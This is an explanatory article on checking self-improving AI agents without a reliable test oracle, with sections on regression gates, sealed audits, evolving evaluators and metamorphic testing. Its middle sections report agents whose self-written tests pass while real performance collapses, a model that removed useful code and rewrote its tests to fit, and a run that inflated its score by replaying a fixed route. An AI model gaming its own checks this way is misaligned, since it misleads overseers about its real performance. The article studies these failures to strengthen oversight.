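# Checking Self-Improving Agents Without a Reliable Test Oracle

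## What is a test oracle, and what is a regression without one?

In software testing, a test oracle is any procedure or person that determines whether a program's observed behavior on a given input is correct. The term dates to William Howden's work in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of judging correctness when no practical, reliable oracle exists. Testers of numerical software, search engines and machine-learning programs have faced this problem for decades.

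The same problem now arises with self-improving agents, AI systems that repeatedly change their own code, prompt, skills or policy based on their results. A policy is the rule or program an agent uses to choose its next action in a given state. Such an agent can produce many versions of itself in a single run, and a person or program has to decide whether each version should replace the one before it. Often nobody can say in advance what the right action is. Software testers have methods for this situation, most of which compare a program's answers with one another instead of with a list of right answers. How much these methods can help an overseer depends on what "right" and "worse" mean when the right answers are unknown.

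### Kinds of oracle

Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* is the classic statement of the problem. Weyuker argued that an oracle that supplies the expected output for comparison is rarely practical to obtain and sometimes does not exist, although testers at the time commonly assumed they had one. People write some programs precisely because they don't already know the answer.

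*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the verdict on a program's behavior comes from. A specified oracle, one of the categories, judges behavior against a description of what the program should do. The leap-year rule, the running example in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), is one such description. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Anyone who has that rule can reject a program that counts 1900 as a leap year.

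A derived oracle checks a program's output against something that already exists, such as an earlier version of the program, its documentation or a record of its past runs. A payroll clerk uses one when comparing the first payslips from new software with last month's. Derived oracles also include metamorphic relations, which state how outputs must relate when inputs are related in a known way, and comparison with a second program that does the same job.

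An implicit oracle requires no knowledge of what the program is for. If a phone app freezes when its owner opens a photo, something is wrong. But there are exceptions, and Barr and colleagues point out that a crash may be the desired result in a system built to find crashes. When no such oracle is available, a person serves as the oracle, such as a bilingual reader who decides whether a machine translation is acceptable.

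Specified oracles had the largest share of the literature, with 317 of the 694 publications. Barr and colleagues note that in practice specifications go out of date quickly, when they exist at all, and that testers fall back on derived oracles or their own judgment.

### Partial oracles

No oracle is infallible. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner describes two ways an oracle can be wrong. It can miss a real fault, or it can raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong. A check on the answer alone misses the fault in a program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and print 4. A test that expects a page from a network printer within one minute raises a false alarm when a working printer is still busy with someone else's long document.

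Barr and colleagues make this more precise using a ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. A real oracle D is sound if it accepts an observed behavior only when G does, and complete if it accepts every behavior that G accepts. An unsound oracle therefore misses some faults, and an incomplete one raises false alarms.

Many useful checks are partial oracles, which are complete but unsound because they test only one necessary condition of correctness. In Kaner's example, a tester who has not multiplied 1.465732 by 2.74312 can still tell that 7,000,000 is wrong, but would not notice that 4.5 is also wrong, since the product is about 4.02. If every correct behavior satisfies the condition, a failure proves a fault, but a pass proves only that the condition held.

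The proof is only as reliable as the condition. Testers sometimes use a tool that suggests rules from a program's runs, and some of these rules will have held only by coincidence. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment by Staats and others on Daikon, one such tool, in which people who reviewed its suggestions misjudged half of the incorrect ones. A tester who adopts an incorrect rule will get false alarms from correct programs. The same problem can arise in property-based testing, where a tester states a general rule and a tool searches many generated inputs for one that breaks it. The rule can be wrong however thorough the search is.

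### One round of self-improvement

Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, uses the name heuristic learning for a process in which a coding agent improves a program by editing it, with no neural network to train. The agent reads rewards, test results, logs and replays, and then rewrites the program's rules, its tests or its own notes. Weng's best-documented case is Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote a player out of ordinary rules and then kept revising it. One round went like this:

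1. Run. Codex played a full game with the incumbent, the version it had accepted so far. The score was 387.
2. Read the results. Codex went through the video and the last few dozen steps of the log. The paddle was returning the ball well, but the ball had settled into a repeating path and was hitting no new bricks.
3. Edit. Codex wrote a candidate, a proposed replacement for the incumbent. When no points had come in for a long time, the candidate aimed the paddle a little to one side of the ball's predicted landing point, to knock the ball out of its loop.
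4. Test. The candidate played and scored 507.
5. Accept or reject. Codex kept the change, and the candidate became the incumbent for the next round.

The last step is the acceptance gate. Further rounds raised the score to 839 and then to 864, the maximum, which the final version reached in all three games. Weng also started 342 unattended runs across 57 Atari games. The instructions required each agent to simplify its code after every new best score and to check that the score had not dropped before keeping the simpler version. No person checked the intermediate steps, so each agent applied the acceptance gate itself.

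Other groups have applied the method to programs that compete against each other in a long-running game (*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, 2026) and to controlling fluid flow (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, 2026).

Before any code exists for a leap-year function, a tester can record that 1900 must give "no", and that test stays valid for every later version. A Breakout player also has a clear aim from the start, to score points, but good paddle work had to come out of trial and error. Nobody had specified that the paddle should sometimes aim to one side of the ball's landing point. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* that a task with a fixed specification can supply an external acceptance criterion, while open-ended heuristic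 learning often leaves the agent to maintain its own tests, because no person can rewrite a full specification after every edit.

### Three ways of lacking the answer

People use "no oracle" to describe quite different situations, and a check that is a convenience in one may be the only evidence in another.

In Breakout, the final score is a trustworthy measure of how well a version played, so 507 is clearly better than 387. But the right action at any given moment is unknown, and the score is little help in deciding whether the paddle should have moved left. Weng found that a low score could mean that Codex had misunderstood the controls, misread the state of the game, set up the evaluation wrongly or chosen a weak strategy. An overseer can notice a worse version by running enough games, but has no reliable way to judge single decisions. Such judgments would show where a fault lies and might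 expose one in situations that ordinary games seldom reach.

Sometimes the only score is a proxy, a number that stands in for what people care about. One of Weng's unattended runs reached 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration and puzzles, by replaying a route of 86 prepared action sequences with almost no reaction to what was on the screen. That score is almost useless as a measure of ability to play the game, and Weng warns against treating the program as a general player. Tests that an agent writes for itself are also proxies, and in the setting Guo and colleagues study, the agent can revise them in the same edit as the policy. When a proxy score rises, an overseer cannot tell from the number alone whether the agent improved or the proxy became easier to satisfy.

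Sometimes there is no trustworthy score. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, give the example of a bank that lets an agent decide loan applications. They describe correctness for agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can have several acceptable answers, and that what is acceptable may depend on who is asking. With loans, if the agent turns an applicant down, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. After release, the program's own checks may be the only way to detect a failure. In the experiments of *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), the checks that Codex wrote missed between 52% and 89% of failures, depending on the environment.

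A partial oracle therefore helps most when an agent's scores are least useful. For the Breakout player, it would mainly help locate faults. For the loan agent, a rule such as "a higher income, all else equal, must not turn an approval into a refusal" might be the only automatic evidence the bank has, and the bank would still have to decide whether the rule is correct.

### Worse than what?

In the textbook chapter *Regression Testing*, Pezzè and Young say that a new version regresses when it fails to correctly provide functionality that it should preserve. Without an oracle, it is hard to judge whether the functionality is correct or should have been preserved. The usual substitute is to call a change a regression if it leaves the agent doing worse than an earlier version on a stated measure. Whether a change counts as a regression can then depend on which earlier version the overseer picks.

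The previous version is the usual choice. Regression testing, as Barr and colleagues put it, assumes that the old version can serve as the oracle for what the program already did. This makes the old version's faults part of the standard, so the comparison will catch a change for the worse but not a mistake that both versions share. It can also miss a slow decline. Suppose a gate allows losses of up to 3 points a round because scores vary from run to run. If ten candidates in a row each score 2 points below the version before, all of them will pass, and the agent will end up 20 points down with no regression recorded.

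Comparing each version with the best earlier one catches declines that a comparison with the starting model would miss. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports a language model that trained itself on programming problems by updating its weights. Its success rate on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell to almost nothing by step 200. A version that scored 50% on the way down would have been twice as good as the starting model but far worse than the best one. However, the highest of many scores is partly luck. Repeated runs of the same self-improvement method can differ widely, as *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found for two methods that store lessons in memory, so a version may not be able to repeat its own record score from a single run.

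A stated requirement does not depend on the agent's history. "The robot must not block the fire exit" applies to every version of the agent. A candidate may outscore all its predecessors and still violate that requirement, or score lower than the incumbent and meet every stated requirement. However, a person has to state the requirements, and in trial-and-error tasks people know only some of them at the outset.

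### When changed behavior is progress

Software testers have long distinguished two kinds of regression testing, a distinction Yoo and Harman (2010) credit to Leung and White in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*. In corrective regression testing, the specification stays the same and only the code or design changes, so old tests keep their expected outputs. In progressive regression testing, the specification has changed too, and testers must judge the new program against the new specification.

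Barr and colleagues describe how each kind of change affects the oracle. Let Dᵢ be the oracle for version i. After a correction, testers can reuse Dᵢ unchanged for version i + 1. When developers add a feature, the new oracle is the old one plus some verdicts on the new behavior. When requirements change, the two oracles disagree on at least one behavior a, so that Dᵢ₊₁(a) ≠ Dᵢ(a), and testers have to replace part of the old oracle. Yoo and Harman observe that most research on choosing and reusing old tests deals with corrections.

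Self-improving agents do not fit neatly on either side. The Breakout player's goal never changed, which makes each edit look corrective. But its way of playing changed a good deal, and a test of how it plays can become what testers call obsolete even if the goal stays the same. Yoo and Harman list three ways a test can become obsolete: its expected output is no longer correct because the specification has changed, it no longer exercises what its designer intended, or it was meant to cover part of the code and no longer adds to that coverage.

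Suppose a tester had watched the 387-point player and written a test to protect its main skill, requiring that the paddle always head for the ball's predicted landing point. The 507-point player would fail that test every time it tried to break a loop, even though it is the better player, because the test was based on a wrong belief about good play. A looser test, requiring only that the paddle reach the ball before it drops off the screen, would suit both versions. Pezzè and Young similarly recommend oracles that capture the essential properties of correct behavior and leave out arbitrary detail, since a small change is then less likely to invalidate them.

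If changed behavior can be progress, any failing test might be obsolete, and an agent allowed to retire tests can remove the evidence of its own regressions. The failure alone doesn't show whether the test is obsolete or the agent has regressed. Somebody needs separate evidence to decide, such as a better score under the conditions of use or a requirement that has changed.

### A rising average and a lost task

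In this invented example, an agent keeps revising a warehouse robot's control program. The overseer tests each version 100 times on each of four floor layouts and counts the successful deliveries.

| Layout | Version 1 (best earlier) | Version 2 (incumbent) | Version 3 (candidate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| Narrow aisle | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| Blocked aisle | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| Crowded floor | 70 | 50 | 70 |
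| Average | 75 | 65 | 70 |

The candidate's average is 5 higher than the incumbent's but 5 lower than that of the best earlier version. If the warehouse requires at least 80 successes on the open floor, the candidate fails, because it no longer handles well a task that both earlier versions did. A gate that compared only averages, and only with the incumbent, would accept it.

The average also weights the four layouts equally. If 70% of real deliveries cross open floor and each other layout accounts for 10%, the expected success rate drops from 80% with the incumbent to 52% with the candidate. But if the warehouse has just filled its open floor with shelving, the open-floor test is obsolete and the candidate is the best of the three, with an average of 80% on the remaining layouts. Choosing between these readings requires knowledge of the warehouse that isn't in the table.

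*RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested four self-improving systems on 20 modeling tasks, before and after they gathered experience on a separate set of scientific data problems. Half of the evolved versions did worse overall. Some that did better overall still did worse on most of the tasks.

The arithmetic may explain part of this. Xu and colleagues define the overall gain as the average of each task's percentage change, which gives great weight to tasks that start from a low score. For example, if one of 20 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, rises from 0.1 to 0.4, it contributes +300%. If fourteen others fall from 0.5 to 0.4, they contribute −20% each, or −280% together. If the remaining five don't change, the overall gain is +1%, even though the mean score has dropped by 0.055.

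The mismatch can also run the other way. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on AI research and development tasks. The model Kimi did better with experience than without it on 17 of 32 tasks and worse on 10, but its mean score was slightly lower with experience. An overseer who recorded only the mean would have seen a small regression and missed both the 17 gains and the 10 losses.

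## What happens when an agent writes the tests it must pass?

In the warehouse example, the overseer wrote the tests and kept them fixed. Many self-improving agents instead write their own tests and revise them along with the program being tested. In an experiment that Guo and colleagues published in July 2026, language models rewrote both an Atari-playing program and its tests for ten rounds.

### The experiment

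Each run began with a weak program made of ordinary rules and a first set of tests. In every round, the model read the current program, the tests and their output, then submitted new versions of the program and tests. The new tests were then run on the new program to produce a self-score between 0 and 1, usually the share of tests passed.

The researchers also calculated a deployment score, which measures performance under the conditions of use. The model never saw this score, and it stayed out of the improvement loop. To calculate it, the researchers had the current version after round ten play 30 complete games, six on each of five hidden random seeds (a seed fixes the chance events in a game), and averaged the points. The hidden games also behaved a little differently from what the model might expect. For example, the game sometimes repeated the player's previous action instead of carrying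 out the new one.

Seven models each worked on five games: Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. The basic version of the experiment had no protection, so a candidate replaced the incumbent no matter how badly it played.

### High self-scores and poor play

All 35 pairs of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70. In 15 of them, the final program scored below random play.

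The gap is easiest to see in Pong, where the first player to reach 21 points wins and a result of −21 means losing every point. Six of the seven models finished at −21, with self-scores between 0.83 and 1.00. GPT-5.5 had a self-score of 1.00 in all five games, but the quality of its programs varied widely. Its Pong program lost every point and its Seaquest program scored nothing, while its Space Invaders program was moderately good, averaging 272 points compared with 148 for random play.

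The count of 15 includes six Pong programs that scored −21, only 0.3 points below the random-play average of −20.7, so it is fairer to call them no better than random. The other 20 programs beat random play, and in Breakout six of the seven did so by a wide margin. But self-scores were high for good and bad programs alike, so an overseer had almost no way to tell them apart.

Some of this gap would probably exist even if the models had written careful tests, because they could not know how the hidden games would differ. The results don't show how much of the gap comes from this and how much from the models' control over their own tests.

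### Failing to find a good program, and failing to keep one

Guo and colleagues distinguish two failures behind the high self-scores. In a failure to discover, the agent never finds a useful program, but its tests pass anyway. Most of the Pong runs look like this. In a failure to retain, the agent finds a useful program but later removes the useful part and changes the tests to fit the new version.

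One unprotected Breakout run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a clear example of the second. Its deployment score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. The share of self-tests passed stayed near 1.00 throughout, so an overseer watching only that number would have missed both the losses and the recovery.

A model that writes its own tests can pass them with a faulty program, even if it isn't trying to cheat. Suppose it misunderstands how the ball bounces off a side wall. It writes the mistake into the program, which sends the paddle to the wrong place, and into the test, which expects the paddle to be there. The test passes because both files contain the same error. A model can also drift toward easier test cases or a narrow measure, such as paddle accuracy, that has little to do with points. Weng warned in *Learning Beyond Gradients* that a policy can learn to exploit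 a test that is too narrow.

The two failures need different remedies. Refusing bad replacements can preserve a good program, but the agent has to find one first. The best Breakout average in any version of this experiment was 35.1, slightly above the human reference of 30.5 but far below the 864 that Codex reached in Weng's work, where it could learn from game scores, logs and videos. The projects also used different models, game conditions and numbers of trials, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the gap fits the idea that discovery depends on informative feedback.

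### Why stricter self-tests did not reliably help

An obvious response is to hold the agent's tests to a higher standard. Guo and colleagues tried two rules for this on Breakout with six of the models. One let the agent change its tests only to strengthen them. The other required each candidate to beat a trivial baseline, so that passing a test any program could pass was not enough.

The table gives the final deployment scores. Each entry is the mean of three runs, and the number after ± is half the difference between the best and worst scores. The last three columns give scores for different acceptance gates, discussed below.

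| Model | No protection | Only stronger tests | Beat a trivial baseline | Gate using agent's own tests | Sealed audit | Audit with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
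| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

Under both rules, four of the six models did worse than with no protection, while average self-scores stayed between 0.78 and 1.00. This is only weak evidence that the rules do harm, because each entry has three runs and GPT-5.5's 7.2 under the first rule is practically the same as its unprotected 7.4. But the results give no sign that either rule reliably helps.

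A test can become stricter while still measuring the wrong thing. If a model has predicted the landing point badly, requiring the paddle to come within two pixels of that point instead of five makes the test harder to pass but no more informative. Requiring a candidate to beat a trivial baseline can let through a large regression. If the incumbent averages 18 points and the baseline 2, a candidate that averages 6 passes easily despite scoring two thirds less than the incumbent. Neither rule compares the candidate with the incumbent on evidence from outside the agent.

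### A limit on what the agent's own evidence can show

Guo and colleagues also prove a general limit. Sort all candidates into those that have regressed and those that have not, and consider everything the agent can see about each one, including its code, its tests and their results. Let P₋ be the probability distribution of this evidence for the regressed candidates, and P₊ the distribution for the others. A gate that relies only on this evidence wrongly rejects some share α of the sound candidates and wrongly accepts some share β of the regressed ones. These two error rates must satisfy

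α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

TV stands for total variation distance. An event that an observer could check, such as "all the tests pass", may happen more often in one group than in the other. The total variation distance is the largest such difference in frequency across all the events an observer could check. It is 0 when the evidence looks the same for both groups and 1 when it separates them perfectly.

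Any gate accepts a share 1 − α of the sound candidates and a share β of the regressed ones. Acceptance is an event that depends on the evidence, so the difference between those shares, 1 − α − β, cannot exceed the total variation distance. Rearranging this bound proves the inequality.

Suppose all tests pass for 90% of sound candidates and 70% of regressed ones, and no other event separates the groups better. The distance is then 0.2, and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8. A gate that accepts a candidate whenever all its tests pass will wrongly reject 10% of the sound candidates and wrongly accept 70% of the regressed ones. A stricter gate can accept fewer regressed candidates only by rejecting more sound ones. To accept only 40% of the regressed candidates, it would have to reject at least 40% of the sound ones. Tossing a coin for each candidate gives a total error rate of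 1, so evidence at a distance of 0.2 improves only modestly on chance.

The result is conditional and does not establish how large the distance is for a particular agent. Good self-written tests could make that distance large. Outside evidence helps only to the extent that it makes sound and regressed candidates easier to tell apart.

Measurements from ordinary coding tasks suggest that the distance can be small. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested suites that four models wrote from a specification alone, running each suite on a correct program written by people and on wrong programs written for the same request. GLM-5.2's suites caught 84% of the wrong programs, but only 42% of its suites passed the correct one, so its misses and false alarms add up to about 74%. Claude Fable 5's suites passed the correct program more often, 56% of the time, but caught only 13% of the wrong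 ones. Its errors add up to 131%, worse than the 100% expected from tossing a coin. These sums are rough, because the estimates of misses rest on only 7 to 20 code repositories per model. The models also had a written specification, which an agent learning Breakout by trial and error lacks.

Agents also write many tests that don't check whether a result is right. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and Sun, 2026) analyzed 5,000 runs in which six models tried to fix issues in real software. The test files contained substantially more statements that print a value than statements that check a condition. The agent then had to decide for itself whether the printed values were right.

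The same weakness can affect training. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), Song, Cai and Zhao studied code models trained repeatedly on their own output. In some runs a fixed outside rule determined which samples were kept, and in others the model reviewed its own code. They proved that if the model accepts what it generates, training with self-review becomes equivalent to training with no review.

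### The sealed audit

Guo and colleagues propose using the agent's tests only for debugging. To decide which version to keep, the acceptance gate runs a sealed audit, a fixed test that the agent can neither write nor see. In the Atari experiment, the incumbent and the candidate both play a set of hidden games, and the audit averages each version's points. No person or language model judges the play. The final deployment score comes from different games, so it stays independent of the gate.

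Let b be the incumbent's audit score and c the candidate's. The gate accepts the candidate if

c ≥ b − δ, where δ = max(δₘᵢₙ, ρ|b|).

Here δ, the largest loss the gate allows, is the larger of a fixed fraction ρ of the incumbent's score and a minimum number of points δₘᵢₙ. With a fraction of 10% and a minimum of 1 point, for example, a candidate needs at least 18 points to replace an incumbent that scores 20, and at least 4 to replace one that scores 5. A candidate therefore doesn't have to be better than the incumbent, and small losses can add up over successive replacements. If the candidate falls short, the system restores the old program and the old tests.

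The design rests on four conditions:

- The system outside the agent fixes the test situations, so the agent cannot choose easy ones.
- The agent cannot see those situations or the resulting scores, so it cannot tailor its program to them.
- The only feedback is "accept" or "reject", because a numerical score could become a new target for the agent.
- A rejected candidate does not carry over into the next round. Measuring a regression achieves little if the worse version stays in use.

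With the sealed audit, all six models reached a higher average in Breakout than with no protection. Gemini-3-Flash had the clearest gain, from 7.9 to 30.0. In 12 further comparisons, using four models on three other games, the audit raised the deployment score in nine, made no difference in two and lowered it slightly in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 204 to 1,092 points in Ms. Pac-Man. Both ties were in Pong, where two models lost every point with or without the audit because they had no good version for it to protect.

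To test whether secrecy matters, the researchers repeated the Breakout runs but showed the agent the audit's scores after rejections. No model did better on average with the scores revealed, and five did worse. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro dropped from 35.1 to 12.7, but the best and worst of its three runs with hidden scores were 52 points apart. Gemini-3-Flash lost only 2 points. Five of the six models still beat their unprotected averages when the scores were revealed. These results suggest that secrecy helps, but they don't establish how much of the benefit depends on it.

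### How much of the gain comes from outside evidence?

The sealed audit both brings in evidence from outside the agent and keeps the incumbent whenever a candidate fails. Keeping the incumbent could help by itself, since much of the damage in the unprotected runs came from overwriting good programs. Guo and colleagues therefore included another gate that also kept the incumbent after a rejection but relied on the agent's own tests.

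The comparison in the table did not control for the number of proposed candidates, so some conditions may have benefited from more searching. The researchers ran a smaller pilot on four models with equal numbers of proposals. The average deployment score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with the gate that used the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with the sealed audit. The agent's own tests therefore achieved about 80% of the audit's gain over no gate. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that gate scored slightly higher than the audit, at 16.4 versus 16.2.

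All three conditions reached similar peak scores. The final version averaged 6.9 points below the peak without a gate and about half a point below it with either gate. Much of the benefit in the pilot may therefore have come from keeping the incumbent, and a smaller part from the outside evidence.

In the larger comparison, by contrast, the agent's own tests account for only about a quarter of the gain. The same four models from the table average 7.5 with no protection, 10.1 with the agent's own tests as the gate and 18.3 with the sealed audit. The results are also unstable. With its own tests as the gate, GPT-5.5 finished at 7.2 in one comparison and 19.9 in the other. The pilot controls better for the amount of searching, but it covers only four models and doesn't report the spread between runs. Together the two comparisons support using a gate that can refuse a candidate and keep the incumbent,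 but how much outside evidence adds beyond that is quite uncertain.

The audit can also be wrong. In one DeepSeek-V4-Flash run, it accepted two early versions and then rejected all 19 that followed. Those rejections look sensible, because the later candidates scored between 5.7 and 8.0 on the audit, against 12.7 to 14.2 for the incumbent. But the second acceptance was a mistake, because the deployment score fell from 17.6 to 13.8 even as the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2. The deployment score then stayed at 13.8. The unprotected run finished lower, at 12.2, but had reached 18.1 along the way. A limited sample of games can rank two versions in the wrong order, and *PACE* (2026) explains that reusing a small hidden test every round gives worse candidates more opportunities to score higher by chance.

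### Evaluators that improve along with the agent

Some researchers think the problem is using a fixed evaluator. As an agent improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and a test that used to separate good versions from bad may start to pass everything. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a search for agents that write scientific papers. When the AI reviewer was fixed, it accepted all 75 of the final agent's validation papers, although it was right about only 78% of a set of papers whose decisions were known.

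Their system lets the evaluators change too, but only at set points in the search. Between those points, one fixed evaluator scores every agent while the system compares possible replacements in the background. A candidate replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher on an anchor, a held-out set of examples with known right answers, such as papers that people have accepted or rejected. The system then deletes the results that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable. If every measured anchor score is within η of the evaluator's true score, a replacement can lower the true anchor score by at most 2η.

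The reviewers in the paper-writing search reached 91% to 95% accuracy on the anchor with replacement on. In the main experiment, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 39% of papers from the writer that had developed alongside its reviewers, and 22% from a writer developed at similar cost with a fixed reviewer. One of the four panel reviewers came from the same search as the first writer, and no human experts judged the papers.

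In the headline result, an agent that developed alongside a code reviewer passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. An agent from a search with fixed evaluators passed 21 (75.0%). The difference is only two tasks, and it is hard to credit the reviewer with them. The search produced the winning agent before it found its last and best reviewer, and Iacob and colleagues report that all the earlier reviewers accepted nearly every patch, whether or not it worked. The last reviewer was more discriminating. On a shared set of patches, it accepted 19% of the faulty ones, down from 85% for its predecessors, but it also accepted only 47% of the correct ones, down from 89%.

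*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that an evolving evaluator helps. In this system, one model session writes a skill (a package of instructions and code for a particular kind of task). A second session, without access to the first session's reasoning or the skill's code, writes tests for the results and explains any failures. Once the results pass those tests, the system runs a hidden set of correct tests and returns only "pass" or "fail". After a "fail", the second session has to write harder tests without any details of what went wrong.

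On 85 professional tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 71.1% with skills made this way, 53.5% with skills written by people and 30.6% with no skills. When the researchers removed the second session, leaving only the hidden verdict, the pass rate fell to 41.1%. Giving the agent just the background documents produced 42.4%. Those last two figures come from single runs, but they suggest that the verdict alone did little to help the agent find a better skill. The second session's explanations gave the agent information that the sealed audit deliberately withholds. However, the hidden tests used to develop each skill appear to be the same ones used to score it, whereas Guo and colleagues kept development and scoring tests separate.

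An example from the same work shows why the hidden tests were still necessary. The task was to find a planet's orbital period from measurements of a star's brightness. The second session's 15 tests all passed because they allowed an error of 1%, but one of the four hidden tests failed because they required five correct decimal places. Later, the second session computed a period of 3.24158 days by a cruder method and flagged the agent's answer of 3.24156 as wrong, although the agent's answer was more accurate.

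Both systems still depend on outside evidence. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that a good anchor limits them to its own standards. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) needs less outside evidence. It improves an agent and its grader in alternate rounds without reference answers, and uses labelled examples only to choose the best versions and decide when to stop. Gao, Pal and colleagues report comparable results without those examples when they run a fixed number of rounds.

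*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no outside score while the agent is working. Its evaluator inspects the results directly, for example by opening a spreadsheet and recomputing the totals. On AutomationBench, a set of 600 office workflow tasks, the pass rate rose from 22.3% to 37.0%. A search that used the benchmark's own scores reached 42.6%, but its method also differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of what a scorer adds. With a fixed evaluator, the pass rate still reached 35.4%, so letting the evaluator evolve contributed relatively little.

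These results count against the claim that an agent can never improve by its own checks. But they come from tasks with a written request, which the evaluator can compare with the finished work. Lin and colleagues also kept the requirements and acceptance rules fixed, and each task lasted only three rounds before everything reset. The Atari agents, by contrast, had to work out what good play looked like while rewriting their own standard for it over ten rounds.

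### Where the audit's score came from

Atari games have a built-in score, so Guo and colleagues only had to set aside some games, hide them from the agent and count the points to build the sealed audit. Their study therefore shows what independent evidence can add where a trustworthy scorer already exists, which is not the case for the bank whose agent decides loan applications.

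## What can be checked by comparing answers to related inputs?

In metamorphic testing, the tester runs a program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be, without knowing the right output for any of them. For example, a higher income must not turn a loan approval into a refusal, so a bank can submit the same application twice with different incomes and compare the decisions.

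Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, introduced the method as a way to learn more from tests that had found no faults, which are usually set aside. They assumed that the program still had faults, and used each passed test to build new tests that might expose them. One of their examples is a program with a planted fault that solves systems of linear equations. The program solved one system of three equations correctly, so substituting the solution back into the equations would not reveal the fault. Swapping the second and third equations cannot change the solution, but the program then failed to find it.

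Testers were already checking numerical programs against mathematical identities before metamorphic testing appeared in 1998, according to *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016). Metamorphic testing extended the idea to relations of any kind, including inequalities. Meta, NASA and Google have since used it, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026).

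### The parts of a relation

The tester starts from a source input and changes it to make a follow-up input. The input relation, Rᵢₙ, describes how the two inputs differ. The output relation, Rₒᵤₜ, describes what must then hold between the two outputs. If f is the function that the program should compute, the metamorphic relation is valid when, for all inputs x₁ and x₂,

Rᵢₙ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒᵤₜ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

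The tester can't observe f, so they run the actual program P on both inputs and check whether Rₒᵤₜ(P(x₁), P(x₂)) holds. For the bank, Rᵢₙ holds when two applications are identical except that the second states a higher income. Rₒᵤₜ holds unless the agent approves the first and refuses the second.

A review also titled *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) gives a broader definition, in which a relation can involve more than two inputs and a follow-up input can depend on the first output. For example, if a planner's shortest route from a to b passes through c, the shortest distances from a to c and from c to b must add up to the length of that route. A rule about one output, such as "a sine lies between −1 and 1", can also expose a fault, but it is not a metamorphic relation because it involves only one input.

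### Two faulty sine programs

For any angle x, the angles x and π − x have the same sine, so a tester can run a sine program on both and check that the outputs agree, allowing for rounding.

A program can compute sin x by adding up the terms of the series x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − … Suppose a programmer has left out everything after the second term. For x = 0.5, the program gives 0.479, which is correct to three decimal places. For x = π − 0.5, it gives −0.431. The two results should be equal because sin(π − x) = sin x, so a tester can tell that the program is wrong without looking up either sine.

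Now suppose another program computes the sine correctly but then flips its sign. It gives −0.479 for both 0.5 and π − 0.5. Every such pair passes because its two outputs match, even though every nonzero output is wrong.

### A route planner and a new road

Adding a road to a map must not increase the shortest distance between two places. Every route on the old map still exists on the new one, so the shortest distance can only stay the same or fall. If map G′ contains every road of map G at the same length, then

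d(G′, a, b) ≤ d(G, a, b).

Chen, Cheung and Yiu planted a fault in a shortest-path program. The fault made the program overwrite the recorded distance to a point whenever it found another route there, even a longer one. They proposed exposing the fault by swapping the start and destination, or by splitting the returned route and planning each part separately.

Adding a road can expose the same kind of fault. Suppose a 10 km road connects A to B, a 4 km road connects A to C, and the planner correctly gives 10 km for the trip from A to B. The tester then adds a 9 km road between C and B. The route through C is 13 km long, so the right answer is still 10 km, but the faulty planner now gives 13 km, and this increase violates the relation.

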